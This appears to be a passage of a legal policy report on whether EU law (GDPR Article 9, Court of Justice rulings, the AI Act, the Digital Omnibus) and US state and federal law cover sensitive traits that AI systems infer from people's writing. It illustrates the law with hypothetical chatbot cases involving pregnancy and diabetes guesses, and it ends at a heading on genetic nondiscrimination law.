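Organisations have also analysed people's writing to make decisions about them. The best-known examples in hiring and insurance are older than today's chatbots. In 2018 The Washington Post reported on Predictim, a service that scanned babysitters' social media posts and gave parents a risk rating for drug abuse, bullying and "bad attitude". Facebook and Twitter soon restricted Predictim's access to their data. HireVue, which sells automated video interviews to large employers, announced in 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces, but it continued to score what they said. The company presents these scores as measures of job skills, and they need not involve any sensitive trait.

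In 2016, the British insurer Admiral planned to offer discounts to young drivers whose Facebook posts suggested they were conscientious. According to The Guardian, short concrete sentences and arrangements to meet at a definite time counted in a driver's favour, while exclamation marks and frequent use of "always" or "never" counted against. Facebook blocked the scheme just before its launch because its terms of use did not allow companies to use Facebook data to decide eligibility. The case is therefore evidence of what an insurer wanted to do, rather than of what a deployed system did.

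In immigration, government agencies make the decisions, and the trait they infer is often political opinion. In 2023 the news site 404 Media reported, citing internal documents, that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement had used a tool called Giant Oak Search Technology to help find social media posts "derogatory" to the United States. In March 2025 Axios reported, citing senior officials, that the State Department would use AI to review the accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for signs of support for Hamas, and would revoke visas on that basis. Three months later, the department began telling student visa applicants to make their social media profiles public. The 404 Media and Axios reports describe what the systems were for but do not measure how often the systems misread posts.

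## Does European law cover inferred traits?

European law covers many inferred traits, at least once an organisation has recorded them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person, including guesses. In *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data, because the term includes opinions and assessments as well as facts. The law is less clear on ordinary text from which someone could infer a sensitive trait but may never do so.

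### Article 9 of the GDPR

Article 9 of the GDPR starts by banning organisations from processing personal data "revealing" someone's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. The ban also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation. "Processing" means almost anything one can do with data, such as collecting, storing, combining or erasing it. Location and income are not on the list. Article 10 covers criminal convictions separately and allows only public authorities and organisations with specific legal authorisation to process data about them.

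Of the ten exceptions, the two that matter most to a chatbot company are explicit consent and data that the person has "manifestly made public". The others cover employment and social security law, emergencies in which the person cannot consent, the internal work of political, religious and trade union bodies, legal claims, substantial public interests set out in law, health care, public health, and research and archives.

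An organisation also needs one of the ordinary legal grounds in Article 6. Businesses rely heavily on a contract with the person and on "legitimate interests", which means the organisation's own interests as long as the person's do not outweigh them. Neither ground is among the ten exceptions for special category data. An online bookshop can keep a customer's cookbook order and address because it needs them to fulfil the contract. But if the order counts as special category data, the shop will usually need the customer's explicit consent.

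### Three judgments on indirect evidence

The Court of Justice first dealt directly with inferred traits in a Lithuanian corruption case. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, including the name of a spouse or partner, and published most of each declaration online. A man known as OT did not file one, and the ethics commission found him in breach. A name is not sensitive in itself, but if a man's declaration names a husband, readers can infer that he is not heterosexual.

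Article 9 of the GDPR covers data "revealing" political opinions and data "concerning" health or sexual orientation. "Revealing" fits data that show something only after a deduction, but "concerning" suggests a more direct link, so a literal reading would cover indirect evidence of someone's politics but not of their sexuality. In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the Court of Justice of the EU rejected that distinction, partly because the GDPR defines health data as data that "reveal" a person's health status. It held that publishing data "liable to disclose indirectly" a person's sexual orientation is processing of special category data. The Court set no minimum probability and hardly needed one, since the case involved a partner's name, which is strong evidence of sexual orientation.

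A year later, in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023), the Court considered weaker evidence. Facebook recorded its users' visits to other websites and apps and linked them to their accounts. The Court held that visits to sites such as a gay dating site or a political party's site fall under Article 9 if they can reveal a sensitive trait, and it left the German court to decide whether they did. The ban applies even if the information is wrong or the company was not trying to obtain it. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them when collecting them, the Court held, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. It also held that visiting a website does not make the visit "manifestly public".

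The Court of Justice of the EU came closest to saying how certain an inference must be in *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024). A German pharmacist sold pharmacy-only, non-prescription medicines on Amazon, and a competitor sued him for not obtaining consent to process health data. The Court's Advocate General, who gives a non-binding opinion before the judges decide, thought that such orders supported only hypothetical or imprecise conclusions about anyone's health, since customers also buy for relatives. *Feeling unwell after the CJEU's Lindenapotheke decision*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, notes that the judges disagreed. According to the Court's press summary, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024), an order links a person to a medicine and its uses. It is enough that the medicine is meant for the customer with "a certain degree of probability", which the Court did not specify.

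Under the ruling, countries may also let a company's competitors sue it over GDPR violations as unfair competition. A competitor may have more money and motivation to sue than a customer.

### When almost any text is sensitive

All three cases involved records with a fairly obvious link to a trait, but language models can use much less obvious links. Religious words in Facebook posts were a clue to diabetes, so on a literal reading of the law, a post about church could be data about both religion and health. A personnel file that lists "wife: Marta" as a woman's emergency contact reveals her sexual orientation, and the same line in a man's file suggests his. Solove objects that sensitive-data categories end up including nearly everything.

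The practical consequences would be severe. An email provider would need explicit consent to store ordinary messages, and under the *Meta* ruling one revealing sentence could bring a whole mailbox under Article 9's ban. If the account holder mentioned her brother's chemotherapy, her consent would not cover him. German law firm HÄRTING's *The handling of sensitive data in online shops* calls the Court's reading "extremely broad". A company could not easily avoid the problem by deleting its sensitive fields, because machine learning may still rely on proxies, as Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* warned after the *OT* judgment.

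Requiring a minimum likelihood would narrow the category, but a threshold such as 50% would work badly for both common and rare traits. In the OkCupid sample, 93% of the writers were straight, so every profile would count as revealing heterosexuality before anyone read it. A list of men with a 30% chance of being gay would not be covered, although that is about seven times the share in the Facebook Likes study and the list could do serious harm. A better test would measure how much the text changes the probability. But that test could cover a text that raised someone's risk of a rare disease tenfold, from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, even though the disease would remain very unlikely.

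Another approach is to look at the organisation's purpose. The UK kept Article 9 after leaving the EU, and its data protection regulator has advised that a surname associated with a religion becomes special category data if a company uses it to target people because of their religion, but not merely because it sits in a customer database. This approach is workable and catches the conduct that people mostly worry about. But it is hard to reconcile with the *Meta* judgment, where the Court said that the company's aim does not matter. It would also have changed the result in *OT*, because Lithuania published partners' names to fight corruption and had no interest in anyone's sexuality.

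The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a middle position in its 2021 guidelines on targeting social media users. It advised that holding large amounts of data that could reveal sensitive traits does not by itself trigger Article 9, as long as the company's processing does not result in such inferences and it has taken measures to prevent them. The guidelines predate all three judgments, and effective measures are harder to find now that language models can infer traits even from redacted text.

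A combined test seems more defensible than any of these alone, though the Court has not adopted it. Article 9 would apply if the organisation draws the inference, or if someone with access to the data is reasonably likely to. The GDPR already uses a similar test to decide whether a person is identifiable, based on the means anyone is "reasonably likely" to use. The combined test would keep the result in *OT*, since anyone could read the declarations, and would exclude most private mailboxes. However, what is reasonably likely depends on cost, and language models have made such inferences very cheap.

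### Rights over a guess

People can ask an organisation for a copy of their personal data under Article 15, and since *Nowak* this should include stored guesses about them. The separate right to take data to another service covers only what the person provided, so a user could move her chats to a competitor but could not insist on moving the profile inferred from them. In *YS* (C-141/12, 2014), immigration applicants could use the right of access to obtain the facts about themselves contained in the legal analysis in their files, but not the analysis itself.

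An inferred trait is harder to correct than a misspelt name. Article 16 of the GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected, but a company that has stored "70% likely to be diabetic" can reply that the estimate was reasonable on the evidence, even if the person does not have diabetes. The person would do better to supply the missing evidence, such as a blood test, and demand that the company update the estimate. If the company had no valid exception under Article 9, the person can instead demand erasure without disputing the estimate's accuracy.

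The right to object under Article 21 depends on the company's legal ground for processing the data. If the company relies on legitimate interests, it must stop processing when a person objects, unless it has compelling reasons to continue. If the objection is to direct marketing, it must always stop. If the company relies on consent, the person can withdraw that consent.

Article 22 adds some protection against fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. It generally forbids basing such decisions on special category data without explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. The Court held in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023) that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A company that sells guesses about people may therefore be responsible even when someone else acts on those guesses.

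Austria's postal service used an algorithm to estimate which parties people might support, based on social and demographic characteristics, and sold the results for targeted election mailings. One man learned that it had given him a high affinity with a party he found offensive, although it had not passed his result on to anyone. In *Österreichische Post* (C-300/21, 2023), the Court held that a violation of the GDPR does not by itself entitle a person to compensation. He had to show that he had suffered damage, but it did not have to reach any minimum level of seriousness.

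Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that these rights are too weak for inferences, because they focus on the data that go into a system and do little to let people challenge what comes out. They proposed a new right for "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputations, are hard to verify, and feed into important decisions. Before using such an inference, a company would have to explain:

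- why the data are an acceptable basis for it
- why the inference is acceptable and relevant to the decision
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person could then challenge an unreasonable inference. An insurer that wanted to use the classifier described earlier to identify depressed applicants from their ChatGPT histories would have to defend a system that was wrong about two thirds of the people it flagged. Even a more accurate system could fail under the proposal if private chats were an unacceptable basis for pricing insurance.

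The word "acceptable" is the weak point, because companies, regulators and the people concerned will often disagree about what it means. Companies may also object that explaining their methods would reveal trade secrets. EU law has not adopted the right in this form, but it has moved slightly towards it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court held that people subject to an automated decision can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. If the company claims a trade secret, a regulator or court must weigh the competing interests. The ruling helps people understand a bad inference, but it does not oblige the company to justify the inference in advance.

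### The AI Act's bans

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems more directly. Its first bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and three of them concern inferences about people.

| What the Act bans | Does it cover typed text? |
|---|---|
| Using biometric data to sort people by race, politics, union membership, religion, philosophical beliefs, sexual orientation or sex life | No, unless the system also uses biometric data |
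| Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Not from the content of the text, according to the European Commission |
| Predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Yes |

Biometric data come from technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as their face, voice or way of walking. The first ban therefore covers a system that guesses people's religion from their photographs, but not one that guesses it from their emails. Health is not on the list, so the ban does not cover guessing illnesses from faces either.

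Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the AI Act's emotion ban covers only systems that use biometric data. The ban itself does not mention biometric data, but the Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system" does. The guidelines give the example that inferring emotions from the way a person types falls within the ban, while analysing the sentiment of a written text does not. The Act therefore does not stop an employer from running staff messages through a language model to find out who is angry, though it generally forbids the employer to infer this from their voices. The GDPR still applies to both. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice could read the ban more broadly. Someone might also argue that a distinctive writing style or dialect is a behavioural characteristic and therefore biometric, but the sentiment example suggests that the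 Commission would resist treating ordinary prose this way.

The crime ban extends beyond biometric data, so it could cover a system that reads people's posts and predicts which of them will become burglars. It does not apply to tools that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Under the guidelines, the ban applies mainly to police forces and to companies acting for them or under a legal duty to assess such risks, and generally not to a company that screens customers to protect its own business. An employer who asks a model whether an applicant already has a criminal record is not predicting a crime, so Article 10 of the GDPR is more relevant. The Court does not appear to have ruled on whether that article covers a guess about a conviction.

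### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending both the GDPR and the AI Act as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. As of December 2026, only the changes to the AI Act have become law.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced approval of the AI Act changes in June, and they have been in force since July, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). They postpone some of the Act's deadlines, and the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, now start in December 2027. They also ban "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, but they do not extend the three bans above to plain text. During the negotiations, the member states insisted that companies should process special category data to find and correct bias only where strictly necessary, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline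 rules on AI*. Auditors sometimes need such data to compare how a system treats different groups.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on the GDPR in the Council on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that the Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. Negotiations between the Council and the Parliament can begin only then. The text could change a good deal, because members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy, according to *Ranking* (2026) by the Austrian privacy campaign group noyb.

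An early leaked draft of the Commission's proposal would have limited Article 9 to data that directly reveal a trait, which would have reversed much of the case law on inference. The Commission dropped this limit before publication. The Council's version leaves the category as broad as it is now but adds an exception for AI. As Cornelißen describes the exception, training data may contain sensitive data only as an incidental residue, and companies may not collect such data deliberately. A company that finds sensitive data must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

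This exception would suit stated facts better than inferences. A developer can search its training data for "I have diabetes" and delete the sentence, but it cannot find every comment from which a capable model could infer diabetes. Even if it could, it might have to delete much of the data. An earlier draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), also specified that the exception should not cover sensitive data collected through users' prompts, or cases where the company needs the data for its purpose.

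The more controversial change, Article 88bis, would let companies rely on legitimate interests when they process personal data to develop or operate AI. According to noyb's *AI* (2026), this would make such processing automatically lawful and amount to "digital expropriation". But Cornelißen reports that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, who would keep their right to object. Even on noyb's reading, Article 88bis would not lift the ban on special category data, because it concerns the ordinary grounds in Article 6.

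Two less prominent changes could also affect inferences. Companies could more easily refuse access requests they consider unfounded or excessive, and people often need an access request to find out that a company has inferred something about them. The Council would also not count pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name, as personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people it describes. But AI agents can now identify some pseudonymous writers cheaply, so this exemption may cover fewer recipients than the Council expects.

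### A pregnancy guess in Spain

Suppose a woman in Seville asks a chatbot whether she can still eat jamón serrano, why coffee has started to smell awful and how late she can safely fly. She does not say she is pregnant, but Spanish doctors often advise pregnant women to avoid cured ham because it can transmit toxoplasmosis. The chatbot saves "probably pregnant" to its memory, as ChatGPT did with health information in the cases described earlier.

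The GDPR applies even if the company is American, because it offers its service to people in the EU. The note is personal data because the company has attached it to her account, and it is health data because pregnancy is part of a person's physical health status. The word "probably" does not help the company after *Lindenapotheke*, and under the *Meta* ruling the note would still count as health data if she turned out not to be pregnant. The dispute over how far Article 9 covers ordinary text matters little for the note, which states the trait outright, but it does matter for her original messages. On the Court's wording, there is a good argument that the company needed explicit consent just to keep her question about ham.

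To keep the note, the company needs a ground under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9. Explicit consent looks like the only realistic exception. A general "memory" setting probably would not be enough, because she would have to know that the company might store conclusions about her health and expressly agree to that. Spanish law is stricter about some other traits. Consent alone cannot lift the ban on processing when the main purpose is to identify someone's ideology, trade union membership, religion, sexual orientation, beliefs or racial or ethnic origin. A system built to label users "probably gay" could therefore be illegal in Spain even if they agreed to it. Health is not on the Spanish list, so she could consent to the pregnancy note.

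If she asks for her data, the company normally has a month to reply and should include the note. If she has not validly consented, she can have the note erased, and if the company uses it to advertise prams to her, she can make the company stop. She can complain to the Spanish data protection agency, although the Irish regulator would usually lead the case if the company has its European headquarters in Dublin. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. To receive compensation, she would have to prove damage, for example that her employer saw an advertisement for prams on her screen and she suffered as a result.

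None of the AI Act's three bans would help her, because she typed her questions and the guess concerns neither emotion nor crime. The Digital Omnibus would not help the company much, because the note is not data left behind in a training set, and under the May draft her prompts would fall outside the new exception.

The chatbot could also have inferred the pregnancy, warned her about toxoplasmosis and saved nothing. The GDPR doesn't exempt inferences that last only as long as one reply, so Article 9 could still apply. She might well be glad of the warning. But if the chatbot had used the inference to steer her towards a more expensive travel insurance policy without telling her, a request for access to her data might turn up only her questions and the replies, not the inference.

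## Do United States privacy laws cover inferred traits?

Several American states regulate inferred traits, but there is no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. Congress has instead passed laws for particular sectors. The best known is HIPAA, the health privacy law, which binds hospitals, doctors, health insurers and their contractors. It would not normally apply to a chatbot company that inferred that a user was pregnant from their questions about ham.

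In June 2026 a House subcommittee debated the SECURE Data Act, a Republican bill that would replace 22 state laws with one national standard, according to the news agency IANS in *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (2026). Supporters want simpler rules for business, while critics expect weaker protection than California already offers. *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026), by the compliance software seller Captain Compliance, counted 49 federal privacy bills by September. None appears to have become a general privacy law, so most of the relevant rules are still state rules.

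### The Federal Trade Commission

The closest thing to a federal rule on inferences came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices in most industries. From 2022 it brought a series of cases against companies that trade in phone location data. Its January 2024 complaint against InMarket described almost 2,000 advertising audiences, including "Christian church goers" and "wealthy and not healthy". In December 2024 it accused Gravy Analytics of an unfair practice for selling inferences about people's medical decisions, political activities and religious views, which the company had drawn from their movements. It brought a similar charge against another data broker, Mobilewalla, and both companies settled.

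Those two charges may be the furthest the FTC goes in restricting inference. Andrew Ferguson, then a Republican commissioner, agreed that selling precise location data without consent was unlawful, but he dissented from the charges about sensitive characteristics. He argued that the statute can restrict how a company obtains data but not what it infers from data it obtained lawfully. He became the FTC's chairman the following month.

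The FTC has continued to act on location data. In January 2026 it finalised an order that bars General Motors for five years from giving drivers' location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies. But that case was about whether drivers had consented to the collection and sale of their data. Since January 2025 the FTC does not appear to have brought a case in which the sensitive inference was itself the violation.

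The FTC can still act against a company that breaks its own promises, whatever the agency's view of inferences. If Meta used chats about religion to choose advertisements after promising not to, the FTC could call that deceptive.

### Three state designs

California, Colorado and Washington all have rules that mention inferences, but each attaches different duties to them.

| State | Operative words | Main duty |
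|---|---|---|
| California | "inferences drawn" from personal information "to create a profile about a consumer" | Disclose the inference on request, and limit the use of sensitive information if the person asks |
| Colorado | inferences "used to indicate" a sensitive trait | Obtain consent first, with a narrow exception |
| Washington | "collect" includes "infer" and "derive" | Obtain consent, or need the health data for something the person requested |

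According to Blanke (2022), the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 was the first American statute to include "inferences drawn" in its definition of personal information. The definition covers inferences used to build a profile of a consumer's preferences, psychological trends, attitudes or intelligence, among other things. The California Attorney General (2022) concluded in a formal opinion that people who ask a company for their data are entitled to see the inferences it has generated internally. A company cannot refuse merely by calling them trade secrets, as Crowell & Moring's *California AG Interprets Inferences Under CCPA* explains.

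The reference to a profile narrows the definition. A chatbot that infers that a user is vegetarian, suggests a recipe and keeps nothing has arguably created no profile, whereas one that saves the inference has. Since 2025 California's definition has also included personal information held in "abstract digital formats", such as an AI system that can output it. This could apply to a model that has memorised facts about someone. A company would probably find it harder to show a user an inference that existed only in the model's internal activity while it processed one message.

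California gives extra protection to "sensitive personal information", which includes data about health, religion, immigration status and sexual orientation. A company generally does not need consent to use this data, but people can tell it to limit the use, broadly to what they would expect from the service. California's *Consumers' Right to Limit Use of Sensitive Personal Information* exempts data that a company handles "without the purpose of inferring characteristics about a consumer". The right therefore applies to an email provider that mines a message about chemotherapy to profile its author, but not to one that only stores the message. This purpose test avoids treating every mailbox as health data, although the EU's Court of Justice rejected this kind of test in the *Meta* case.

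Colorado requires consent for "sensitive data inferences." The Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Regulations* define these as inferences that a company makes from personal data, alone or combined with other data, and uses to indicate someone's race or ethnicity, religion, health, sex life, sexual orientation or citizenship. Location and browsing records may not be sensitive until someone uses them this way. The department's original examples were using location data to infer that a person had visited a mosque and was therefore Muslim, and using browsing data to infer sexual orientation.

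The rules have changed slightly since then. Colorado Department of Law's *Version 2 of Proposed Draft Amendments to the CPA Rules* (2025) deleted the location example but kept the browsing example and the statement that data "revealing" a trait include inferences. According to Captain Compliance's *Colorado Attorney General's Office Finalizes Latest Colorado Privacy Act Rulemaking*, the location example had become unnecessary because the statute now lists precise location as sensitive in its own right.

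A company can make a sensitive inference about someone over 13 without consent only if it meets all four conditions in Colorado Department of Law's *Duty Regarding Sensitive Data*:

- the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable person from the context
- the company permanently deletes the inference within 24 hours, or as soon as it finishes the processing if that is earlier
- it does not pass the inference to any processor, affiliate or third party
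- it uses the data only for the purpose it disclosed.

To use this exception, a business would probably need to run the language model on its own machines, even if its chatbot uses a guess in only one reply and then deletes it. Most businesses instead rent their models from a developer such as OpenAI or Google. A "processor" is any company that handles data on another's behalf, so if the developer's servers produce the guess, the business can hardly claim that no processor has it.

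Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers only health, but its wording on inferences is the most explicit. Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.373.010* defines "collect" to mean "buy, rent, access, retain, receive, acquire, infer, derive, or otherwise process" health data. The Act's limits on collecting health data therefore also apply to inferring it. Health data include information "derived or extrapolated from nonhealth information", including by machine learning, that a company uses to link a person to a health condition.

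*Protecting Washingtonians' Personal Health Data and Privacy* (2025), from the Washington State Attorney General's Office, gives Target's reported "pregnancy prediction score" as an example of protected health data. Purchases of toilet paper or deodorant are ordinarily not health data, but a guess about someone's health based on them could be. The office treats non-prescription medicines the same way, so an order for hay fever tablets becomes health data only if the seller draws a conclusion about the customer's health. In *Lindenapotheke*, by contrast, the European court held that the order itself was health data.

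A company in Washington needs consent to collect health data unless it is necessary for a product or service the person requested. The wording in Washington State Legislature's *Collection or sharing of consumer health data* (2026) has not changed since the rule took effect in 2024. IAPP's *Assessing necessity under state health privacy laws* points out that neither Washington's act nor a similar Nevada act defines "necessary". Companies will want to read the term broadly, since almost any guess about a customer can make a recommendation slightly better.

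These laws have some large gaps compared with European law. None of the three states lists political opinions or criminal records as sensitive. Colorado and Washington also exclude people acting as employees or job applicants, whom federal employment statutes protect in other ways.

Some state laws may also not cover traits inferred from public writing. Colorado's definition of personal data excludes anything people intentionally post on a website without restricting who can see it, and its definition of a sensitive inference requires that the inference be based at least partly on personal data. A company that fed someone's public Reddit comments to a model, as Staab and colleagues did, could therefore argue that Colorado's consent rule did not apply. Washington also excludes publicly available information, but the company would have to argue that a diagnosis the person never stated is public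 because the comments are public. In California, the attorney general's opinion treats an inference as personal information even if the company drew it from public sources.

### Automated decisions and newer laws

California has also made rules about decisions that companies make using inferences. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) announced that businesses using automated technology to make "significant decisions" must comply with new duties from 1 January 2027. These decisions concern matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care, but not advertising. The business must tell people about the technology beforehand, explain on request how it affected them and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Privacy World's *California Privacy Agency Rolls Out New Regulations and Approves $1.35 Million Penalty*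 (2025) describes the final rules as "far less burdensome than originally proposed".

Some inferences also require a risk assessment, which weighs the dangers of a company's plans against the benefits. According to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, this applies when a company automatically infers traits from people's presence in sensitive locations or from systematic observation of them as workers, applicants or students. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Pivotal CCPA Regulations on AI, Cyber Audits and Risk Governance* lists intelligence, ability and economic situation among the traits. An employer that monitored all its staff's messages to judge their reliability would need an assessment under this rule. An employer that ran a single cover letter through a model probably would not, but it might need one for another reason,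 such as using the model to make the hiring decision.

Colorado has replaced its 2024 AI law with a narrower one on automated decisions. The new act covers systems whose output includes "predictions, recommendations, classifications, rankings, scores", according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). That wording is broad enough to cover most guesses about people, provided they feed into an important decision. But Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* explains that the state dropped the old law's requirements for impact assessments and reasonable care, and kept mainly duties to tell people about the technology and about adverse outcomes. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 if the attorney general finishes the necessary rules by then.

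Another Colorado law, signed in May 2026, requires chatbot operators to estimate their users' ages, according to the Colorado Department of Law (2026). If the estimate relies on what users write, operators will have to analyse everyone's conversations to find the children, even though Colorado otherwise requires consent for many inferences drawn from such data.

Connecticut, following California, now entitles people who ask a company for their personal data to also receive any inferences the company has derived from that data. The amendments that added this right took effect in July 2026.

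### What enforcement there has been

State enforcement of privacy law is fairly active. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Privacy, Security and AI Enforcement Report* (2026) draws on 307 actions by state attorneys general on privacy, cybersecurity and AI. But the cases with the largest penalties tend to concern simpler failures. In February 2026 California's attorney general announced a $2.75 million settlement with an entertainment company, then the largest under the state's privacy act. Troutman Pepper Locke's *California AG Announces Largest CCPA Enforcement Settlement to Date* reports that the company had failed to honour opt-out requests across all its devices and services. The California privacy agency's $1.35 million penalty in 2025 was also largely about opt-outs.

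The California case most relevant to inference is the attorney general's $1.55 million settlement with the website Healthline in July 2025. Healthline had given advertisers the titles of articles that people read, including articles for people newly diagnosed with a serious illness. Such a title strongly suggests that the reader is ill, without stating it. Healthline agreed to stop sharing titles that link a reader to a diagnosis. The chatbots that Bekos and colleagues tested were leaking conversation titles, which can suggest an illness in the same way.

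California's privacy agency has acted against data brokers that sell profiles, though on the narrower ground that they failed to register as brokers. In February 2025 Background Alert agreed to shut down until 2028. It had drawn inferences from billions of public records to build profiles of people, and the agency stressed that such inferences are personal information. In January 2026 the agency fined Datamasters $45,000. Datamasters had sold lists of people with Alzheimer's disease or drug addiction.

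Only the attorney general and district attorneys can enforce Colorado's privacy act, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Privacy Act (CPA)*. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Assistant AG Highlights Colorado's Next Phase of Privacy Regulation* reports that a state official listed sensitive data among the attorney general's office's priorities at a 2026 conference. The office does not appear to have announced a penalty for a sensitive data inference.

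Washington's My Health My Data Act lets individuals sue, and the first plaintiff to do so filed on 10 February 2025. Orrick's *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington's My Health My Data Act* (2025) describes the case, a proposed class action against Amazon. The plaintiff objected to Amazon's collection of location data through software inside other companies' apps, on the theory that people's movements can reveal their medical visits. A later suit against a cannabis retailer involved information that required little inference, including customers' medical marijuana card numbers, according to Mondaq's *Cannabis Retailer Sued Under My Health My Data Act*.

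None of these cases involved a guess by a language model, and no regulator or court appears to have applied the three states' inference provisions to such a guess. Terms.Law's *CCPA/CPRA and AI Inference*, a lawyer's memo, argues that California's wording creates obligations for businesses that use AI on Californians' data. This is a natural reading of the statute, but it is untested.

### A diabetes guess in a supermarket

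Suppose a large supermarket chain offers a shopping assistant built on a rented language model. A customer asks how many grams of carbohydrate are in a tin of lentils, which bread raises blood sugar least, and whether orange juice or cola works faster when she feels shaky. She never mentions diabetes, but the assistant adds "probably diabetic" to her customer profile. The chain wants to use the label for advertising and perhaps sell it to a maker of glucose monitors.

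| | California | Colorado | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the chain keep the label without her consent? | Yes, if it gives notice | No | Only if a service she requested makes it necessary |
| Can she see it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can she have it deleted? | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Can the chain sell it? | Yes, unless she opts out | With her consent | With her signed authorisation |
| Can she sue over the label under the privacy act? | No | No | Yes, if it caused her a financial loss or damaged her property |

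In California, the label is personal information because it is part of a profile, and it is very likely sensitive because it concerns her health. The chain cannot use the exemption for data handled without the purpose of inferring characteristics, because it inferred one. She can demand that the chain stop using the label for advertising, but she has to know about the label first. Deletion is uncertain because the statute gives people a right to delete information that a business collected "from" them, and the chain produced the label itself, using the questions she supplied. The new rules on automated decisions would not help her, because choosing an advertisement is not a significant decision.

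In Colorado, the chain needed her consent before it drew the conclusion, and agreeing to general terms of service would not count as consent. The 24-hour exception does not cover a label the chain intends to keep. Even if the assistant had used the guess for one answer and then discarded it, the exception would probably not apply because another company runs the model.

Washington's act is more lenient about that disposable guess. She asked for help choosing bread that would not raise her blood sugar, so the chain can argue that it had to infer something about her health to answer well. Using a rented model is also less of a problem, because the act does not count passing data to a processor as sharing if the processor needs the data to provide the service. Saving the label for future advertising, which she did not request, is much harder to defend. If she sues, Washington's consumer protection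 law requires her to show that the label injured her "business or property", and embarrassment alone would not be enough.

The guess could also be wrong about whom it describes, because she might be shopping for her father. The label "probably diabetic" still attributes a condition to her, and she can ask to have it corrected in California or Colorado. A more careful chain might write "someone in this household has diabetes", which would be just as useful for selling glucose monitors. California's definition of personal information expressly includes information about a household, as WilmerHale's *California Office of the Attorney General Clarifies What Constitutes an Inference* (2022) explains. Colorado and Washington define it in terms of an individual, so the chain could argue there that the vaguer label falls outside the rules.

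## What does genetic nondiscrimination law teach?

The state privacy laws that mention inference have barely reached the courts, but genetic law has a longer record. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA), which the US Congress passed in 2008, bans employers and health insurers from using genetic information. A separate provision largely bans them from asking for or buying it. Genetic information matters to an employer mainly because of what it predicts. For example, a woman with a harmful variant of the BRCA1 gene may be perfectly healthy but has an unusually high risk of breast cancer.

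Congress passed GINA before there was much genetic discrimination to stop. Areheart and Roberts (2019), in *GINA, Big Data, and the Future of Employee Privacy*, a study of the statute's first decade, explain that people were turning down useful genetic tests for fear of losing their insurance or job over a bad result. There were a few real cases, including one described in NHGRI's *Genetic Discrimination*, an overview by the US government's genome research institute. The railway company Burlington Northern Santa Fe secretly tested employees for a rare genetic condition that can cause carpal tunnel syndrome. The company claimed it was trying to find out whether its workers' many repetitive-stress injuries were work-related. It settled with the government in 2002.

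### Two bans and a broad definition

Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibiting Employment Discrimination on the Basis of Genetic Information* (2011), an employer may not refuse to hire people, fire them or otherwise treat them worse "because of genetic information". It also may not "request, require, or purchase" such information about employees, job applicants or the relatives of either. An employer can break this second rule just by asking, even if the person refuses to answer.

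Health insurers face similar bans. They may not use genetic information to decide whom to cover or what to charge, and they may not require genetic tests. The ban on use has become less important since the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which stops health insurers from turning people away or charging them more for almost any medical reason.

The legal definition of "genetic information" includes not only a person's own genetic test results but also relatives' test results and illnesses. eCFR's *Definitions specific to GINA*, the current federal regulation, extends "relatives" as far as great-great-grandparents and the children of first cousins. It also includes dependants by marriage or adoption, so an adopted son's asthma is genetic information about his father, although the two share no recent ancestors.

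Congress included relatives' illnesses in GINA because employers could use them as what a House committee called a "surrogate for genetic traits". GINA explicitly bans this proxy, family history, but not others. The statute excludes age and sex, and the regulation excludes race and ethnicity unless they come from a genetic test. GINA also excludes illnesses the employee already has, which fall under disability law.

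### Accidents and public sources

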